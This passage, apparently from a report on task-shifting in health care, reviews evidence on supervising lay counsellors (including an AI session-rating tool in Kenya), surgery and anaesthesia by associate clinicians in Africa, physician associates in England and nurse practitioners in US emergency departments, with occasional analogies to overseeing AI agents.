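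It is also unclear whether the arrangement will last. The state pays the psychiatrists' salaries, but project money paid for the lay counsellors and for the WhatsApp groups' mobile data and moderation. Only 50 to 60% of the budget for training and refresher courses was spent.

Other programmes have had similar trouble as they grew. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* reports that overburdened health systems struggled to maintain quality and fidelity in the WHO's Thinking Healthy Programme, a treatment for depression around childbirth. Direct observation is especially hard to keep up. A Shamiri supervisor whose ten counsellors each lead a one-hour session a week would need ten hours a week to listen to every session. Lilan and colleagues report that, in practice, people review only 10 to 15% of sessions.

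At that rate, if reviewers choose sessions at random, a counsellor who leads one group through its four sessions has a 52 to 66% chance that nobody listens to any of them. The supervisor then depends on the counsellor's own account, and da Silva and colleagues note that trainees may leave out relevant information. The same arithmetic applies when reviewers sample AI decisions, as in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, but software that makes thousands of similar decisions gives reviewers a much larger sample.

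### Language models that rate sessions

Software might be able to review the sessions that people can't listen to. Lilan and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute that runs Shamiri, tested a tool called shamiriAI on 52 recorded sessions from six Kenyan schools in 2025. A speech recognition model transcribes the session, which may mix English, Kiswahili and a slang called Sheng. Another program removes names and places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores the session from 1 to 7 in six areas and writes a report for the supervisor, who decides what to tell the counsellor.

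Two supervisors from other parts of the programme also rated each session without seeing the tool's scores or each other's. The table compares the tool's scores with the average of the two supervisors' ratings.

| Area | Tool's mean score | Supervisors' mean score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required contents: compulsory parts of the session | 3.2 | 6.1 | 6% |
| Specifics: the right topic and activities for that week | 5.5 | 5.8 | 79% |
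| Thoroughness: enough depth and time for reflection | 4.8 | 5.8 | 40% |
| Clarity: language suited to the students | 4.5 | 5.9 | 40% |
| Skill: open questions, validation and similar techniques | 6.5 | 5.9 | 71% |
| Purity: nothing from outside the programme | 6.3 | 6.1 | 73% |

The tool and the supervisors disagreed most about the compulsory parts of the session, such as explaining confidentiality and its exceptions. Lilan and colleagues suggest that the tool looked for the scripted words while supervisors accepted a paraphrase. The transcripts may also have missed short phrases, since the speech recognition got about one word in three wrong in a separate test. The supervisors may have been too generous as well. Nobody checked item by item what the counsellors had said, so the study doesn't show whether the tool or the supervisors were right.

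The figures do not justify Lilan and colleagues' view that the tool is already good enough on specifics and purity to support supervisors' decisions. The supervisors' average score for purity was never below 5, so a program that gave every session a 6 would always have been within one point, while the tool was within one point 73% of the time. A better test is whether the tool gives higher scores to the sessions that supervisors rated higher. On the study's main measure of this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the tool's results ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, and none was clearly different from zero.

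Those low figures are partly due to how the supervisors scored. They gave nearly every session a high score, which left little difference for the tool to detect, and they agreed only moderately with each other. On another statistic, which is less affected by bunched scores, the tool's agreement with the supervisors' average score was 0.69 to 0.76 for specifics, skill and purity, while the supervisors' agreement with each other was 0.42 to 0.60. The tool's higher figures don't make it the better judge, because an average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's score.

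The researchers also randomly assigned 34 counsellors to supervisors who received the tool's reports and 13 to ordinary supervision. Independent raters gave the two groups similar scores, but with only 14 recorded sessions from the ordinary group, the comparison could have missed a small or moderate effect. Lilan and colleagues plan a larger trial that will also measure students' depression and anxiety.

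Software can do better in easier conditions. A commercial system trained on about 2,500 rated sessions of individual therapy in English matched the reliability of human raters on its overall score, whereas the Kenyan team had eight hours of recordings for adapting its speech recognition. Google has also released newer models since the study.

A supervisor needs such a tool mainly to find the few sessions that went badly. The pilot could not test whether the tool does this, because the human raters scored no session below 4 in any area. The researchers could record role-plays in which a counsellor leaves out the confidentiality warning or ignores a student's hint about suicide, mix them with ordinary sessions, and count how many of the role-plays the tool flags. AI tools that check clinicians' decisions need the same kind of test.

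## Surgery and anaesthesia by clinicians who are not doctors

In parts of Africa where doctors are scarce, clinicians without medical degrees do much of the surgery and anaesthesia. A lay counsellor can often correct a badly handled session the following week, but a surgeon cannot undo a cut, and an anaesthetist who cannot get oxygen into an unconscious patient has only minutes to find another way.

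Some mistakes in surgery and anaesthesia leave more time for correction than others. A hernia may return months after its repair, and a surgeon can usually operate again. Heavy bleeding after a caesarean section can kill within hours, and a blocked airway can kill within minutes. The evidence on delegation is strongest for hernia repair and weakest for anaesthesia, where there is the least time to correct a mistake.

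### Who operates, and on what

Associate clinicians, such as clinical officers, are health workers with more training than nurses but less than doctors. In Malawi and Mozambique, they take a three-year foundation course and then spend a year as hospital interns or in surgical training, according to *A comparison of clinical officers with medical doctors* (Wilson, Lissauer and colleagues, 2011). In Sierra Leone, community health officers with a three-year diploma and at least two years' work experience can apply for a three-year surgical programme that includes an internship. CapaCare, a Norwegian charity, has run the programme with the health ministry since 2011.

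Of 47 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 19 legally allow clinical officers to provide obstetric care, but only five allow them to perform caesareans. *Trends in the aetiology of urogenital fistula* lists the five as Burkina Faso, Malawi, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zaire (now DR Congo). The count dates from 2007, before Sierra Leone began its programme.

Where the law allows it, associate clinicians may do most of the operating. In *Postoperative outcome of caesarean sections and other major emergency obstetric surgery*, Chilopora, Pereira and colleagues (2007) recorded 2,131 operations in 38 Malawian district hospitals over three months. Clinical officers performed 88% of them. Some of the operations were caesareans that also involved removing the uterus, repairing a rupture or tying the fallopian tubes. At a central hospital in Mozambique, clinical officers with surgical training did nearly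 half the caesareans, while doctors did all the planned ones. In Sierra Leone, associate clinicians performed 58% of caesareans in 2023, and they also repair hernias.

### The Sierra Leone hernia trial

An inguinal hernia is a bulge of tissue, often bowel, through a weak spot in the groin. In *Outcomes After Elective Inguinal Hernia Repair Performed by Associate Clinicians*, Ashley, Ashley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 230 men at a rural hospital to have a hernia repaired with synthetic mesh by either an associate clinician or a doctor. A coordinator opened the sealed envelope containing each assignment only when the next patient on the list went into the operating theatre, so nobody could direct the harder cases to one group. The doctors who examined the men afterwards did not know who had operated.

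The main outcome was whether the hernia had returned after a year, with a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. One man withdrew before surgery.

| | Associate clinicians | Doctors | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia returned within a year | 1 of 109 (0.9%) | 7 of 102 (6.9%) | −6.0 (−11.2 to −0.7) |
| Any complication at two weeks | 34 of 115 (29.6%) | 34 of 114 (29.8%) | −0.2 (−12.1 to 11.6) |
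| Wound infection needing antibiotics | 6 of 115 (5.2%) | 4 of 114 (3.5%) | 1.7 (−3.6 to 7.0) |
| Died within a year | 2 of 111 (1.8%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | −1.0 (−5.1 to 3.0) |

None of the deaths seemed to result from the surgery. Ashley, Ashley and colleagues (2025) report in *Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians* that after five years, the hernia had returned in 2 of the associate clinicians' patients (1.7%) and 8 of the doctors' (7.0%). The difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.059).

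The trial is good evidence that these associate clinicians were no worse than the doctors at this operation, but weak evidence that they were better. *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* reports that only six associate clinicians and five doctors performed the operations. Each treated about 21 men, so one or two doctors with poor technique could have caused most of the seven recurrences.

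With 21 patients per operator and an assumed correlation of 0.05 among each operator's patients, the formula for cluster trials implies that the 229 patients provide roughly as much information as 115 independent ones. The interval for recurrence would then run from about 13 points better to 1 point worse for the clinicians who were not doctors. That still excludes the 5-point margin, but it no longer shows that the doctors did worse.

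Nobody died within 30 days, but with only 115 patients, the associate clinicians' true death rate could have been as high as 2.6%. The usual rate after adult groin hernia surgery in sub-Saharan Africa is about 0.6%.

The patients were also unusually suitable for surgery. The researchers took only fairly healthy men whose hernia could be pushed back in and had not been repaired before. They turned away 531 of the 918 people they screened for the trial and the course that preceded it. The trial included no women, children or emergency cases, though all three are part of ordinary hernia surgery.

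### Counting supervised operations

The doctors had finished medical school and an internship with at least six months of general surgery. The associate clinicians knew less medicine but had spent three years learning to operate. Ashley and colleagues suspect that medical school and internship in Sierra Leone do not prepare doctors well enough to operate alone. A similar study in Ghana also suggests that general training matters less than one might expect. After a year, hernias had returned in 0.9% of non-specialist doctors' patients and 2.8% of specialist surgeons' patients.

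This is plausible for a standard operation. Someone who repairs hernias in healthy men repeats the same steps on much the same anatomy, so practice improves most of what determines the result. Broader knowledge helps when the lump is not a hernia or the patient deteriorates, but the trial's entry rules excluded most such cases. Neither study randomised the amount of practice, so this explanation is still a guess.

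Everyone who operated in the trial first had to pass a practical course. Ashley, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Standardised Competency-Based Training of Medical Doctors and Associate Clinicians in Inguinal Repair*, describe how it worked:

1. The 13 trainees already repaired hernias on their own with stitches, and had typically done about 55 such operations.
2. After a day of theory, each trainee assisted a trainer at least once, then led operations while the trainer assisted.
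3. A consultant surgeon was always in the theatre, and trainers took over any case that was too difficult.
4. Trainers scored each operation from 1 to 5. To pass, a trainee needed at least two overall scores of 4 or 5, with two consultants judging separately.

Eleven trainees passed after leading five or six operations on average. The two who failed were both doctors. A hospital that relied on qualifications alone would have let these two operate, and the doctors' results in the trial might then have been even worse.

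A pass mark of two good operations is still fairly low. A trainee who operates well enough only 70% of the time has a 49% chance of two good operations in a row, and will probably pass eventually if allowed to keep trying. Six operations without a serious injury are also compatible with a true injury rate of almost 40%. A few good operations can therefore confirm that a trainee has learned the technique, but not that the trainee rarely causes serious harm. Surgeons also keep improving long after their first few operations. In an earlier study of hernia repairs, the average operating time fell from 80 minutes in the first five operations to under 50 after 30.

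This practice can harm patients. Wound infections occurred in 8.5% of the 129 men who had surgery during the course and 3.1% of those in the trial that followed. The trial rate is based on seven infections, but the 2021 report counted ten, and with that figure the difference could be due to chance. Five years later, 13% of the training patients reported recent pain, compared with 5% of the trial patients, though the training patients had been in somewhat poorer health beforehand.

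### Caesarean sections

No randomised trial compares caesareans performed by associate clinicians with those performed by doctors. Wilson and colleagues combined six non-randomised studies covering 16,018 women in five African countries. Odds ratios above 1 favour the doctors.

| Outcome | Studies | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mother died | 6 | 1.46 (0.78–2.75) |
| Baby died before or soon after birth | 5 | 1.31 (0.87–1.95) |
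| Wound became infected | 2 | 1.58 (1.01–2.47) |
| Wound reopened | 3 | 1.89 (1.21–2.95) |

Wilson and colleagues correctly concluded that deaths did not differ significantly, but that doesn't mean clinical officers and doctors were equally safe. About 9 in 1,000 of the doctors' patients died. Given that rate, the confidence interval for mothers' deaths ranges from 2 fewer per 1,000 with clinical officers to 15 more.

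The comparison is also confounded in both directions. Clinical officers looked worse than they were partly because they tended to work in rural hospitals, where blood for transfusion and intensive care may be lacking. In Mozambique, doctors also did all the planned caesareans, which are safer than emergency ones. In one Malawian study of about 8,000 operations, clinical officers' patients had twice the odds of dying as doctors' patients (odds ratio 2.01, 1.19 to 3.38). After adjustment for rural setting, haemorrhage and other differences, the odds ratio fell to 1.4 (0.7 to 2.9). But if some of the haemorrhages happened during surgery, adjusting for them would also hide harm the surgeon caused.

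Other differences made clinical officers look better. At one hospital in Zaire, doctors operated on the most critical cases. Doctors also seem to have taken harder cases in the Malawian district hospitals that Chilopora and colleagues studied, where about 4% of the doctors' caesareans also involved removing the uterus, compared with 1% of the clinical officers'.

Obstetricians and clinical officers in Burkina Faso are hard to compare because their hospitals and patients differed. *A cost-effectiveness study of caesarean-section deliveries* shows that obstetricians did 53% of their operations in national hospitals, where clinical officers did none. But 85% of the obstetricians' patients had come from another facility, compared with 71% of the clinical officers', and such patients may have been in labour for longer. The fairest comparison would have been between clinical officers and non-specialist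 doctors, who worked almost entirely in district hospitals, mostly rural ones. Wilson and colleagues instead grouped these doctors with the obstetricians. Clinical officers' patients had three times the odds of dying of the combined group's patients (odds ratio 3.01, 1.65 to 5.47), but nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the surgeon.

The wound problems are easier to link to technique, and Wilson and colleagues suggest more training. They note that in one study 97% of caesareans used a vertical cut, which reopens more often than a horizontal one. However, the figure seems to cover patients in both groups, so it could explain a high rate of reopened wounds but not a difference between the groups.

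Newer research from Sierra Leone has not removed the confounding. *Caesarean section performed by medical doctors and associate clinicians in Sierra Leone* (van Duinen, Kamara and colleagues, 2019) followed patients at all nine hospitals where both groups operated, and found associate clinicians non-inferior to doctors on maternal deaths. But *A cross-sectional study of caesarean deliveries performed by medical doctors* (Westendorp, Jalloh and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups' patients needed caesareans for different reasons. Among 1,786 caesareans at nine government hospitals, doctors did 27 of the 36 for a ruptured uterus and 76 of the 120 for a baby in distress. Associate clinicians did more of the caesareans for twins or because of an earlier caesarean.

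Westendorp and colleagues suggest that doctors take the more complicated cases. That is probably part of the explanation, but at five of the nine hospitals one group of clinicians did about 85% or more of the caesareans, so whether a doctor operated depended heavily on which hospital a woman reached.

For many women, the realistic alternative to an associate clinician is no operation. Only 4.4% of births in Sierra Leone are by caesarean, while Westendorp and colleagues put the rate that clearly benefits mothers and babies at about 10%. The operation is dangerous there whoever performs it. *Reducing Decision to Incision Time Interval for Emergency Cesarean Sections* gives a death rate of 1.5% in 2016, 30 times that of high-income countries. The evidence supports letting trained associate clinicians operate where no doctor is available, but it is too weak to justify replacing a doctor who is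 already there.

### Anaesthesia

The evidence on anaesthesia is weaker still. Sobhy, Zamora and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Anaesthesia-related maternal mortality in low-income and middle-income countries* that anaesthesia kills 1.2 of every 1,000 women who have obstetric surgery in these countries (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.7). It accounted for 13.8% of deaths during or after caesareans (9.0 to 20.7).

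When the anaesthetist was not a physician, 9.8 women per 1,000 died of any cause (5.2 to 15.7), compared with 5.2 per 1,000 when the anaesthetist was a physician (0.9 to 12.6). The intervals overlap widely, and the two rates come from separate sets of studies because no study compared the groups directly.

Deaths that investigators blamed on the anaesthesia differed much less, at 1.8 per 1,000 when a non-physician gave it (0.25 to 4.3) and 1.3 when a physician did (0.16 to 3.1). If those judgements are roughly right, most of the gap in total deaths came from something else, such as sicker patients or poorer hospitals. Sobhy and colleagues call anaesthesia by non-physicians a major risk factor, but these figures cannot establish that. *Bridging the human resource gap in surgical and anesthesia care* reports that a Cochrane review found the data too poor to support a conclusion.

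The evidence for training non-physicians is clearer. In Malawi, 2.4% of women died when the anaesthetist had no formal training in anaesthesia, compared with 0.9% when the anaesthetist was formally trained (odds ratio 2.7, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.6). This comparison is fairer because both groups did similar jobs in the same country, though the trained anaesthetists may have worked in better hospitals.

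The type of anaesthetic may matter as well. Women had about three times the odds of dying under general anaesthesia as under spinal and similar methods (3.3, 1.2 to 9.0). Urgency again makes the comparison hard to interpret, since anaesthetists may choose general anaesthesia for women who are already bleeding heavily. But general anaesthesia carries a particular danger, because the anaesthetist has to put a tube into the windpipe and keep stomach contents out of the lungs. Of 124 deaths with a known cause, 45% involved problems with the airway or breathing and 31% involved stomach contents entering the lungs.

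### Getting help before it is too late

A surgeon who finds something unexpected halfway through an operation usually has to finish it, whereas a nurse who is unsure about a repeat prescription can stop and refer the patient. Most escalation in surgery therefore has to happen before the first cut, just as a software agent needs approval before it deletes something permanently. The hernia trial's entry rules excluded complicated patients in advance. A short list of permitted operations also screens out cases before surgery, and it lets each clinician repeat those operations often enough to stay skilled.

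Hospitals have less choice about who operates in an emergency. Westendorp and colleagues report that Sierra Leone has no formal protocol for deciding whether a doctor or an associate clinician performs a caesarean. The choice depends on who is available and how experienced they are, and often only one of the two is at the hospital. A hospital could decide in advance that a doctor will operate on every ruptured uterus if one can reach the theatre within a set time, and that otherwise the associate clinician will start at once. The same reasoning applies to referring a child with pneumonia.

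The South African nurses could telephone a specialist about a prescription, but a blocked airway leaves no time for a call. An anaesthetist in trouble needs a second skilled person in the building. Where there is none, the safest course is to use spinal anaesthesia whenever the patient's condition allows it and to monitor the patient with a pulse oximeter for early warning.

Few programmes record whether the operator needed help. Binda, Livergant and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring and evaluation strategies for surgical task-shifting and task-sharing interventions*, found 1,753 examples of evaluation measures in 228 publications on surgical task-sharing. The most common kind covered complications and other results of surgery. Only 40 measures (2%) concerned how often the operator needed expert assistance or referral, and 132 (7.5%) concerned the training programme itself.

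The measurement was also poor. Most of the studies had no unbiased assessment of results, and only 25 of the 71 that compared groups showed adequately that the groups had been similar at the start. The longest evaluation lasted five years. Programmes that published nothing may well measure less than these did.

Even deaths can go unexplained when records are poor. *Scale up of anaesthesia services in underserved rural Tanzania* describes a project whose staff visited health centres to supervise and mentor anaesthesia providers, and investigated every maternal death. They could not complete the same investigation at the comparison centres because the records were inadequate.

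## Physician associates in England and nurse practitioners in American emergency departments

The men in the Sierra Leone hernia trial already had a diagnosis when they reached the operating theatre, so the researchers could list who was eligible. A hospital cannot sort patients this way when they arrive with stomach pain, which may come from indigestion or a trapped loop of bowel. Doctors call these patients undifferentiated, meaning that nobody has yet worked out what is wrong with them, and finding out is a large part of the job. A rule that lets a worker treat indigestion but not a trapped bowel gives little protection, because a worker who mistakes the bowel problem for indigestion will believe the case is within scope.

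England's health service has let physician associates see patients, and the American health service for military veterans has let nurse practitioners do the same. Both groups have less training than doctors. The English evidence comes mostly from inquests, surveys and small studies, while the American evidence comes from over a million emergency visits.

### How England expanded the role

Physician associates in England take a two-year postgraduate course, usually after a science degree, and cannot prescribe drugs. Doctors usually take a five-year medical degree and then a two-year foundation programme. *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025), an independent review commissioned by the government, traces the expansion of the associate role in the National Health Service (NHS). General practices employed fewer than 20 associates in mid-2015 and the equivalent of over 2,000 full-time associates in June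 2024. The number in hospitals rose from about 100 in 2015 to over 1,600 in 2025. A 2023 national workforce plan aimed for 10,000 associates by 2037.

There was no national definition of what physician associates should do. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP, 2023) described each associate's scope as an agreement between that associate and a senior doctor, so it could differ across thousands of pairs. Some hospitals that were short of doctors used associates to fill gaps in the doctors' rotas. Leng found little evidence that the supervising doctors had training or extra time for supervision.

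The review surveyed 6,864 associates and colleagues in 2025. Resident doctors, in the table below, are qualified doctors still in postgraduate training.

| View | Associates | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The associate's role is clearly defined here | 84% | 5% of resident doctors |
| Very or extremely confident in associates' supervision | 90% | 33% of consultants, 32% of GPs, 7% of resident doctors |
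| Associates in general practice can appropriately diagnose illness | 98% | 29% |
| Associates in hospitals can appropriately diagnose illness | 94% | 14% |

Respondents chose to take part during a bitter public dispute, so the figures may exaggerate the split. Even a much smaller gap would matter, because an associate and a supervisor who disagree about what the associate may do will also disagree about which cases to hand over. *Paraprofessionals as liminal professionals* (McGivern, 2026) draws on 126 interviews at five NHS hospitals, in which associates also described continuing ambiguity about their scope and their place between doctors and nurses.

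### What the inquests found

Three patients died after an associate misjudged an undiagnosed illness.

Emily Chesterton, aged 30, went to her GP surgery with calf pain and shortness of breath on 31 October and 7 November 2022, and saw the same physician associate both times. She had a blood clot in her lungs. The coroner, quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Physician associates* (2023), concluded that the surgery should have sent her to hospital immediately and that she would probably have lived if it had done so on either day. Practice Business reports that the surgery's review found the associate had failed to introduce herself properly.

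Ben Peters, aged 25, went to a Manchester emergency department that same November with chest pain, an aching arm and shortness of breath. Patient Safety Learning's *Man who died after heart problem was dismissed as anxiety* reports that an associate diagnosed a panic attack and an inflamed stomach. A supervising consultant agreed without seeing him. Peters died within a day from a tear in his aorta. The tear was a complication of what Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Benedict Peters Prevention of future deaths report* (2023) describes as an undiagnosed heart defect.

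Pamela Marking, aged 77, went to an emergency department in Surrey in February 2024 after vomiting blood-stained fluid. Her abdomen was tender, and memory problems prevented her from giving a full history. *Pamela Marking* (Henderson, 2025), the coroner's report, describes how a physician associate diagnosed a nosebleed and sent her home. The associate had not examined her groin, where a full examination would probably have found a hernia. She came back two days later with part of her bowel trapped and starved of blood, inhaled her stomach contents as the anaesthetic took effect, and died. The coroner found that the handling of her first visit and the way the anaesthetist put her to sleep both contributed to her death.

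In the last two cases the associate did consult a senior doctor. But a consultant who hears only the associate's account cannot allow for a sign the associate never looked for. Henderson put "supervising" in quotation marks and concluded that the associate had in effect acted independently. Bindmans' *Relevant Aspects of Coronial Law* (2025), a court document from lawyers challenging the medical regulator, lists supervision that relied on the associate to escalate as a common theme in the deaths. It puts one side's case, but the coroners' findings support it on this point. The nurses in Rajasthan who could telephone a doctor had backup with the same weakness.

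Someone who approves an AI agent's work after reading only its summary is in the same position as the consultant. It helps to ask for the evidence behind the summary, or to ask a fixed set of questions, such as whether the associate examined the groin, but neither is as good as looking at the patient.

A fourth death involved a procedure rather than a diagnosis. Kearsley (2024), in *Susan Pollitt*, reports that a junior doctor at a hospital in Oldham ordered a drain for fluid in a patient's abdomen, although consultants had decided that she did not need one. The associate who inserted it did not know that the hospital limited such drains to six hours. It stayed in for 21 hours, and the patient died of an infection. A specialist nurse had certified the associate as competent to insert these drains, but the form covered only the technique, not consent, risks or aftercare.

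Patients and relatives often did not know who was treating them. Mrs Marking's son thought the associate was a doctor, and according to the BBC's *'My wife died because the NHS used cheap labour'*, so did Mrs Pollitt's husband. This confusion removes a safeguard, because patients who know that no doctor has seen them can ask for one. Bereaved families told Leng that they would have sought further help had they known.

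Inquests cannot show how common such errors are, or how often doctors make them. For the review, the health care regulator searched coroners' warning reports from 2013 to 2025 and found five that mentioned physician associates. Four concerned hospitals and one concerned general practice, so hospitals had a larger share of the reports than of physician associates. Five reports are too few to support a comparison with doctors.

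### What the Leng Review recommended

The review found no randomised trials of physician associates. Most of its 24 core studies were small, and few properly accounted for how ill the patients were or how closely the associates were supervised. One of them, by Halter and colleagues, used the records of 8,816 patients at three emergency departments. Patients who saw an associate were about as likely to return within a week as those who saw a doctor in the second year after medical school. But the study could reliably detect only a difference of 50% or more, so it could have missed noticeably worse results for associates.

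Similar results would not show that associates can replace doctors, either, since supervisors may have caught some of their mistakes. In another study, though, senior doctors were less likely to review an associate's treatment plan than a second-year doctor's. The review gives no statistical test for that difference. If it is real, those hospitals gave associates more independence than they gave doctors with more training.

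Leng concluded in July 2025 that there was no convincing reason to abolish the role and no case for leaving it unchanged. The main recommendations were:

- **Undiagnosed patients:** associates should not see them except under clearly defined national protocols, which the review's reasoning limits to adults whom triage staff have classed as having minor ailments.
- **Title:** "physician associate" should become "physician assistant", with standard clothing and badges to distinguish assistants from doctors.
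- **Supervisors:** a named doctor should be each assistant's line manager, and doctors should get training and time for supervision.
- **First jobs:** new assistants should spend at least two years in hospitals before they work in general practice or mental health.
- **Safety data:** reporting systems should record which staff group was involved.

Many doctors wanted a fixed national scope of practice. Leng decided against it after hearing that it would be unworkable and unenforceable, and that other health professions do not have one. The review instead offers template job descriptions for new assistants, with formal certificates for skills they learn later.

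Under a particularly useful rule in the template for general practice, a patient must see a GP next time if an assistant's first consultation does not lead to a diagnosis and successful treatment. Like the Friendship Bench's fixed questionnaire, the rule does not depend on the assistant noticing that something is wrong. It would have sent Emily Chesterton to a GP on 7 November, when treatment could probably still have saved her. An AI agent that answers customers' questions could refer anyone who comes back with the same problem to a human. The rule would not help a patient like Ben Peters, who died before he could return.

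The restriction on undiagnosed patients is based more on judgement than on outcome data. Doctors' safety concerns were almost always about diagnosis and initial treatment, and an unusual disease is easiest to miss when symptoms are new. That seems a good enough reason for caution. But if a doctor must assess every patient first, the assistant saves the doctor less time, and some patients will wait longer. The review found no data on whether associates had improved access to care, so the size of these effects is unknown.

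### Objections, and a protocol that reopened the argument

Health secretary Streeting (2025) accepted all 18 recommendations of the independent review of physician associates on the day it was published. NHS England's *Response to Recommendations from the Independent Review of Physician Associates* (2025) collects the letters it then sent about carrying them out, including one to the associates.

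The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, thought the review too lenient and called it an "inadequate response" to a patient safety scandal (Ireland, 2025, *PAs and AAs 'should be renamed assistants'*).

Associates' supporters thought the Leng Review too harsh and challenged its implementation in court. They argued that the review had found no evidence that associates were unsafe, and that the government had acted without publishing an assessment of the likely effects. The High Court initially refused permission for the case based on the written papers and rejected the claim that Leng had tried to appease particular groups. According to Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026), a judge heard the request again in September 2026 and reserved judgment.

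The review did not establish whether associates are safe, so their supporters are right that it did not show them to be unsafe. The two sides disagree mainly about who should have to prove their case. It seems reasonable to ask for evidence of safety before associates take on new tasks in which a rare mistake can kill. That argument is weaker for work they have done for years, where a sudden restriction also has drawbacks.

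In October 2026 Leng published a draft of the national protocol, which was broader than the review had suggested. The Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2026) reports that the draft would let assistants assess undiagnosed patients in hospitals and emergency departments, and limited groups of these patients in general practice. Doctors from about the fourth year of specialist training could each supervise up to three assistants day to day. Pye (2026), in *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*, adds that the assistant must belong to a consultant-led team and that a doctor must make the final diagnosis.

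The British Medical Association does not want physician associates to assess undiagnosed patients. Doctors' Association UK objects that nobody can know at triage which apparently minor complaint hides a serious disease. That is true, but doctors face the same uncertainty, and triage can reduce it by sorting patients by symptoms instead of diagnoses. The three patients whose illnesses associates misjudged had chest pain, calf pain with breathlessness, and abdominal pain with vomiting. A protocol could send everyone with these symptoms to a doctor. However, a list of such symptoms is easy to write after these patients have died, and one long enough to catch the next unusual case might leave associates with few patients.

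How well the requirement that a doctor make the final diagnosis protects patients depends on how the doctor makes it. A consultant agreed with the diagnosis in Ben Peters's case. If the doctor may decide after a conversation, without examining the patient, the protocol allows the same failure again. Examining each patient takes time. If three assistants each see two new patients an hour (an invented rate), their supervisor has ten minutes for each of those patients and no time for anyone else.

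In DAUK's *Physicians standing together* (2026), 39 signatories ask the Royal College of Physicians to reject the draft. Pye's *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government was still consulting 84 organisations and had refused to name them.

### Nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments

England has no study large enough to compare associates and doctors on the same kinds of patient. The closest evidence concerns American nurse practitioners, who are nurses with postgraduate training in diagnosis and treatment. Since 2016 the Veterans Health Administration has allowed them to practise without a physician's supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared them with physicians in the agency's emergency departments. The working paper covered 1.1 million cases from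 2017 to 2020, 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians (Becker's Hospital Review, *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*). The *American Economic Review* has since published the study (American Medical Association, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*).

A direct comparison of nurse practitioners and physicians would mislead if sicker patients tend to see physicians. Chan and Chen therefore used changes in staffing. A patient who arrives when more nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to how ill the patient is.

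Suppose that an extra nurse practitioner on a shift raises the share of patients who see one from 20% to 40%, and that preventable hospital admissions among all patients rise from 1.00% to 1.04%. Only the additional 20% of patients had a different kind of clinician, so the rise of 0.04 points must come from them. The implied effect of seeing a nurse practitioner is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

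This works only if patients are similar whoever is on duty and if staffing affects them only through who treats them. If shifts with more nurse practitioners also had fewer staff in total, longer waits could cause extra admissions, which the estimate would wrongly include in the effect of nurse practitioners. The result also applies only to patients who might see either profession, not to those a department would always send to a physician.

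On average, nurse practitioners used more resources than physicians, and more of their patients had a preventable hospital admission within 30 days. In Chan and Chen's July 2022 draft, nurse practitioners' visits were 11% longer and their patients' medical costs were 7% higher. The gap varied with how complex and severe the case was, so the average is a poor guide to which patients a nurse practitioner should see.

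Clinicians within each profession also differed from one another more than the two professions did on average, so many nurse practitioners did better than many physicians. To see how this can happen, suppose skill follows a bell curve in both professions and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would then outperform a randomly chosen physician 36% of the time. (The overlap also matters when researchers compare AI with nurse practitioners, because the result may depend on which ones they recruit.)

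Setting scope by each person's results therefore seems better than setting it by job title, but serious errors are too rare to make that easy. The study had about 730 cases per clinician. If 1% of patients had a preventable admission, a typical clinician would have about seven, and chance alone could produce anything from 2 to 13. The researchers could estimate how much skill varied overall, but a department manager could not reliably identify the weakest clinicians from such counts.

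Nursing organisations dispute the findings. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* quotes the Emergency Nurses Association's concerns about the study's method and about playing down nurses' contribution. The American Medical Association, which publicised the study, represents physicians and so has an interest in the result.

### Why trials of nurses look more favourable

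Randomised trials have mostly found similar results when nurses replace doctors. *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and colleagues, 2026), a review for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found little to no difference between the two. The review covered 82 trials with over 28,000 patients in 20 countries, and deaths, safety events and patients' own ratings of their health were all similar, according to Cochrane's *Nurses match doctors delivering hospital care*. An earlier Cochrane review, *Substitution of doctors by nurses in primary care* (2005), found broadly similar outcomes outside hospitals.

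These results may not conflict with Chan and Chen's. The hospital trials averaged about 340 patients each. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to detect a rise in preventable admissions from 1.0% to 1.2%. Each of the 82 trials could therefore have missed a difference of that size, which would matter to a health service with millions of patients.

The work was probably different too. Butler and colleagues covered inpatient units and outpatient clinics, where many patients have a known condition that the nurse manages. The South African nurses who renewed HIV prescriptions did similar work. In an emergency department, the clinician has to diagnose the patient first. Some nurses in the trials also specialized in one field, and some worked under a doctor, whereas the veterans' nurse practitioners could handle a wide range of complaints alone.

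England's anaesthesia associates give this explanation a little support. They help anaesthetise patients whose condition the surgical team already knows, and one consultant usually supervises two of them. Leng reports fewer safety concerns about them, and 62% of their current supervisors were very or extremely confident in the supervision, compared with 45% of physician associates' supervisors. Despite these more favourable opinions, their rate of "never events" (serious incidents that should always be preventable) was higher than that of trainee anaesthetists. The evidence is also limited, because the NHS had only about 120 full-time equivalents, mostly at hospitals that were keen on the role.

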